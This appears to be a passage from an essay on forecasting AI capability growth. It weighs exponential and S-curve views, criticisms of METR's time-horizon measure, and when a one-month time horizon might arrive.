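Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think the burden of proof falls on people who treat a transformation by AI as certain. They think the dispute depends less on technical facts than on beliefs about history, such as whether technologies follow exponentials or S-curves. They describe Kurzweil's answer to the S-curve problem, which is that each technology levels off but a steeper one replaces it, so the total keeps growing exponentially. The sequence of AI techniques fits that picture well so far. The sequence of disk techniques also fit it well until about 2010, when the next technique was late.

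In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output, extended his law of acceleration to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. His example is a good warning against extending trends over long spans, but it is weak evidence about the next year or two. A forecast that time horizons will level off soon also needs a reason to expect that now.

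Other critics accept the trend but doubt what it measures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. This assumes that jobs consist of tasks like METR's, which the trend can't support. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work in METR's November tests, and that he welcomed the move to more creative evaluations. He and Arvind Narayanan regard AI as a normal technology, whose effects will spread over decades because organisations take time to adopt it. On that view, a time horizon of 400 hours in 2027 would change working life much less than people might expect from the number.

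Naam makes the most specific case. By his reconstruction, the leading model had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times the figure for real research tasks inside OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes. This ratio is higher than his matched ratio of 33 because it compares the best model anywhere with the models OpenAI was using. If the in-house figure is growing more slowly than the benchmark figure, the worked forecast above doesn't apply to agent autonomy at work.

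METR has been cautious about whether growth will slow or speed up. In its original paper, it expected limits on compute to slow growth somewhat, though more work on algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and that a one-month time horizon would then arrive sooner.

The first half of that last prediction has held up well. METR published it in March 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Twenty months later, METR measured a time horizon of about 40 hours and reported the speed-up at Anthropic. The second half is still open. At a steady rate, models would reach a one-month time horizon around July 2027, and ordinary scatter could move that date by about three months either way. Only a much earlier date would be good evidence that AI research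 had sped up progress.
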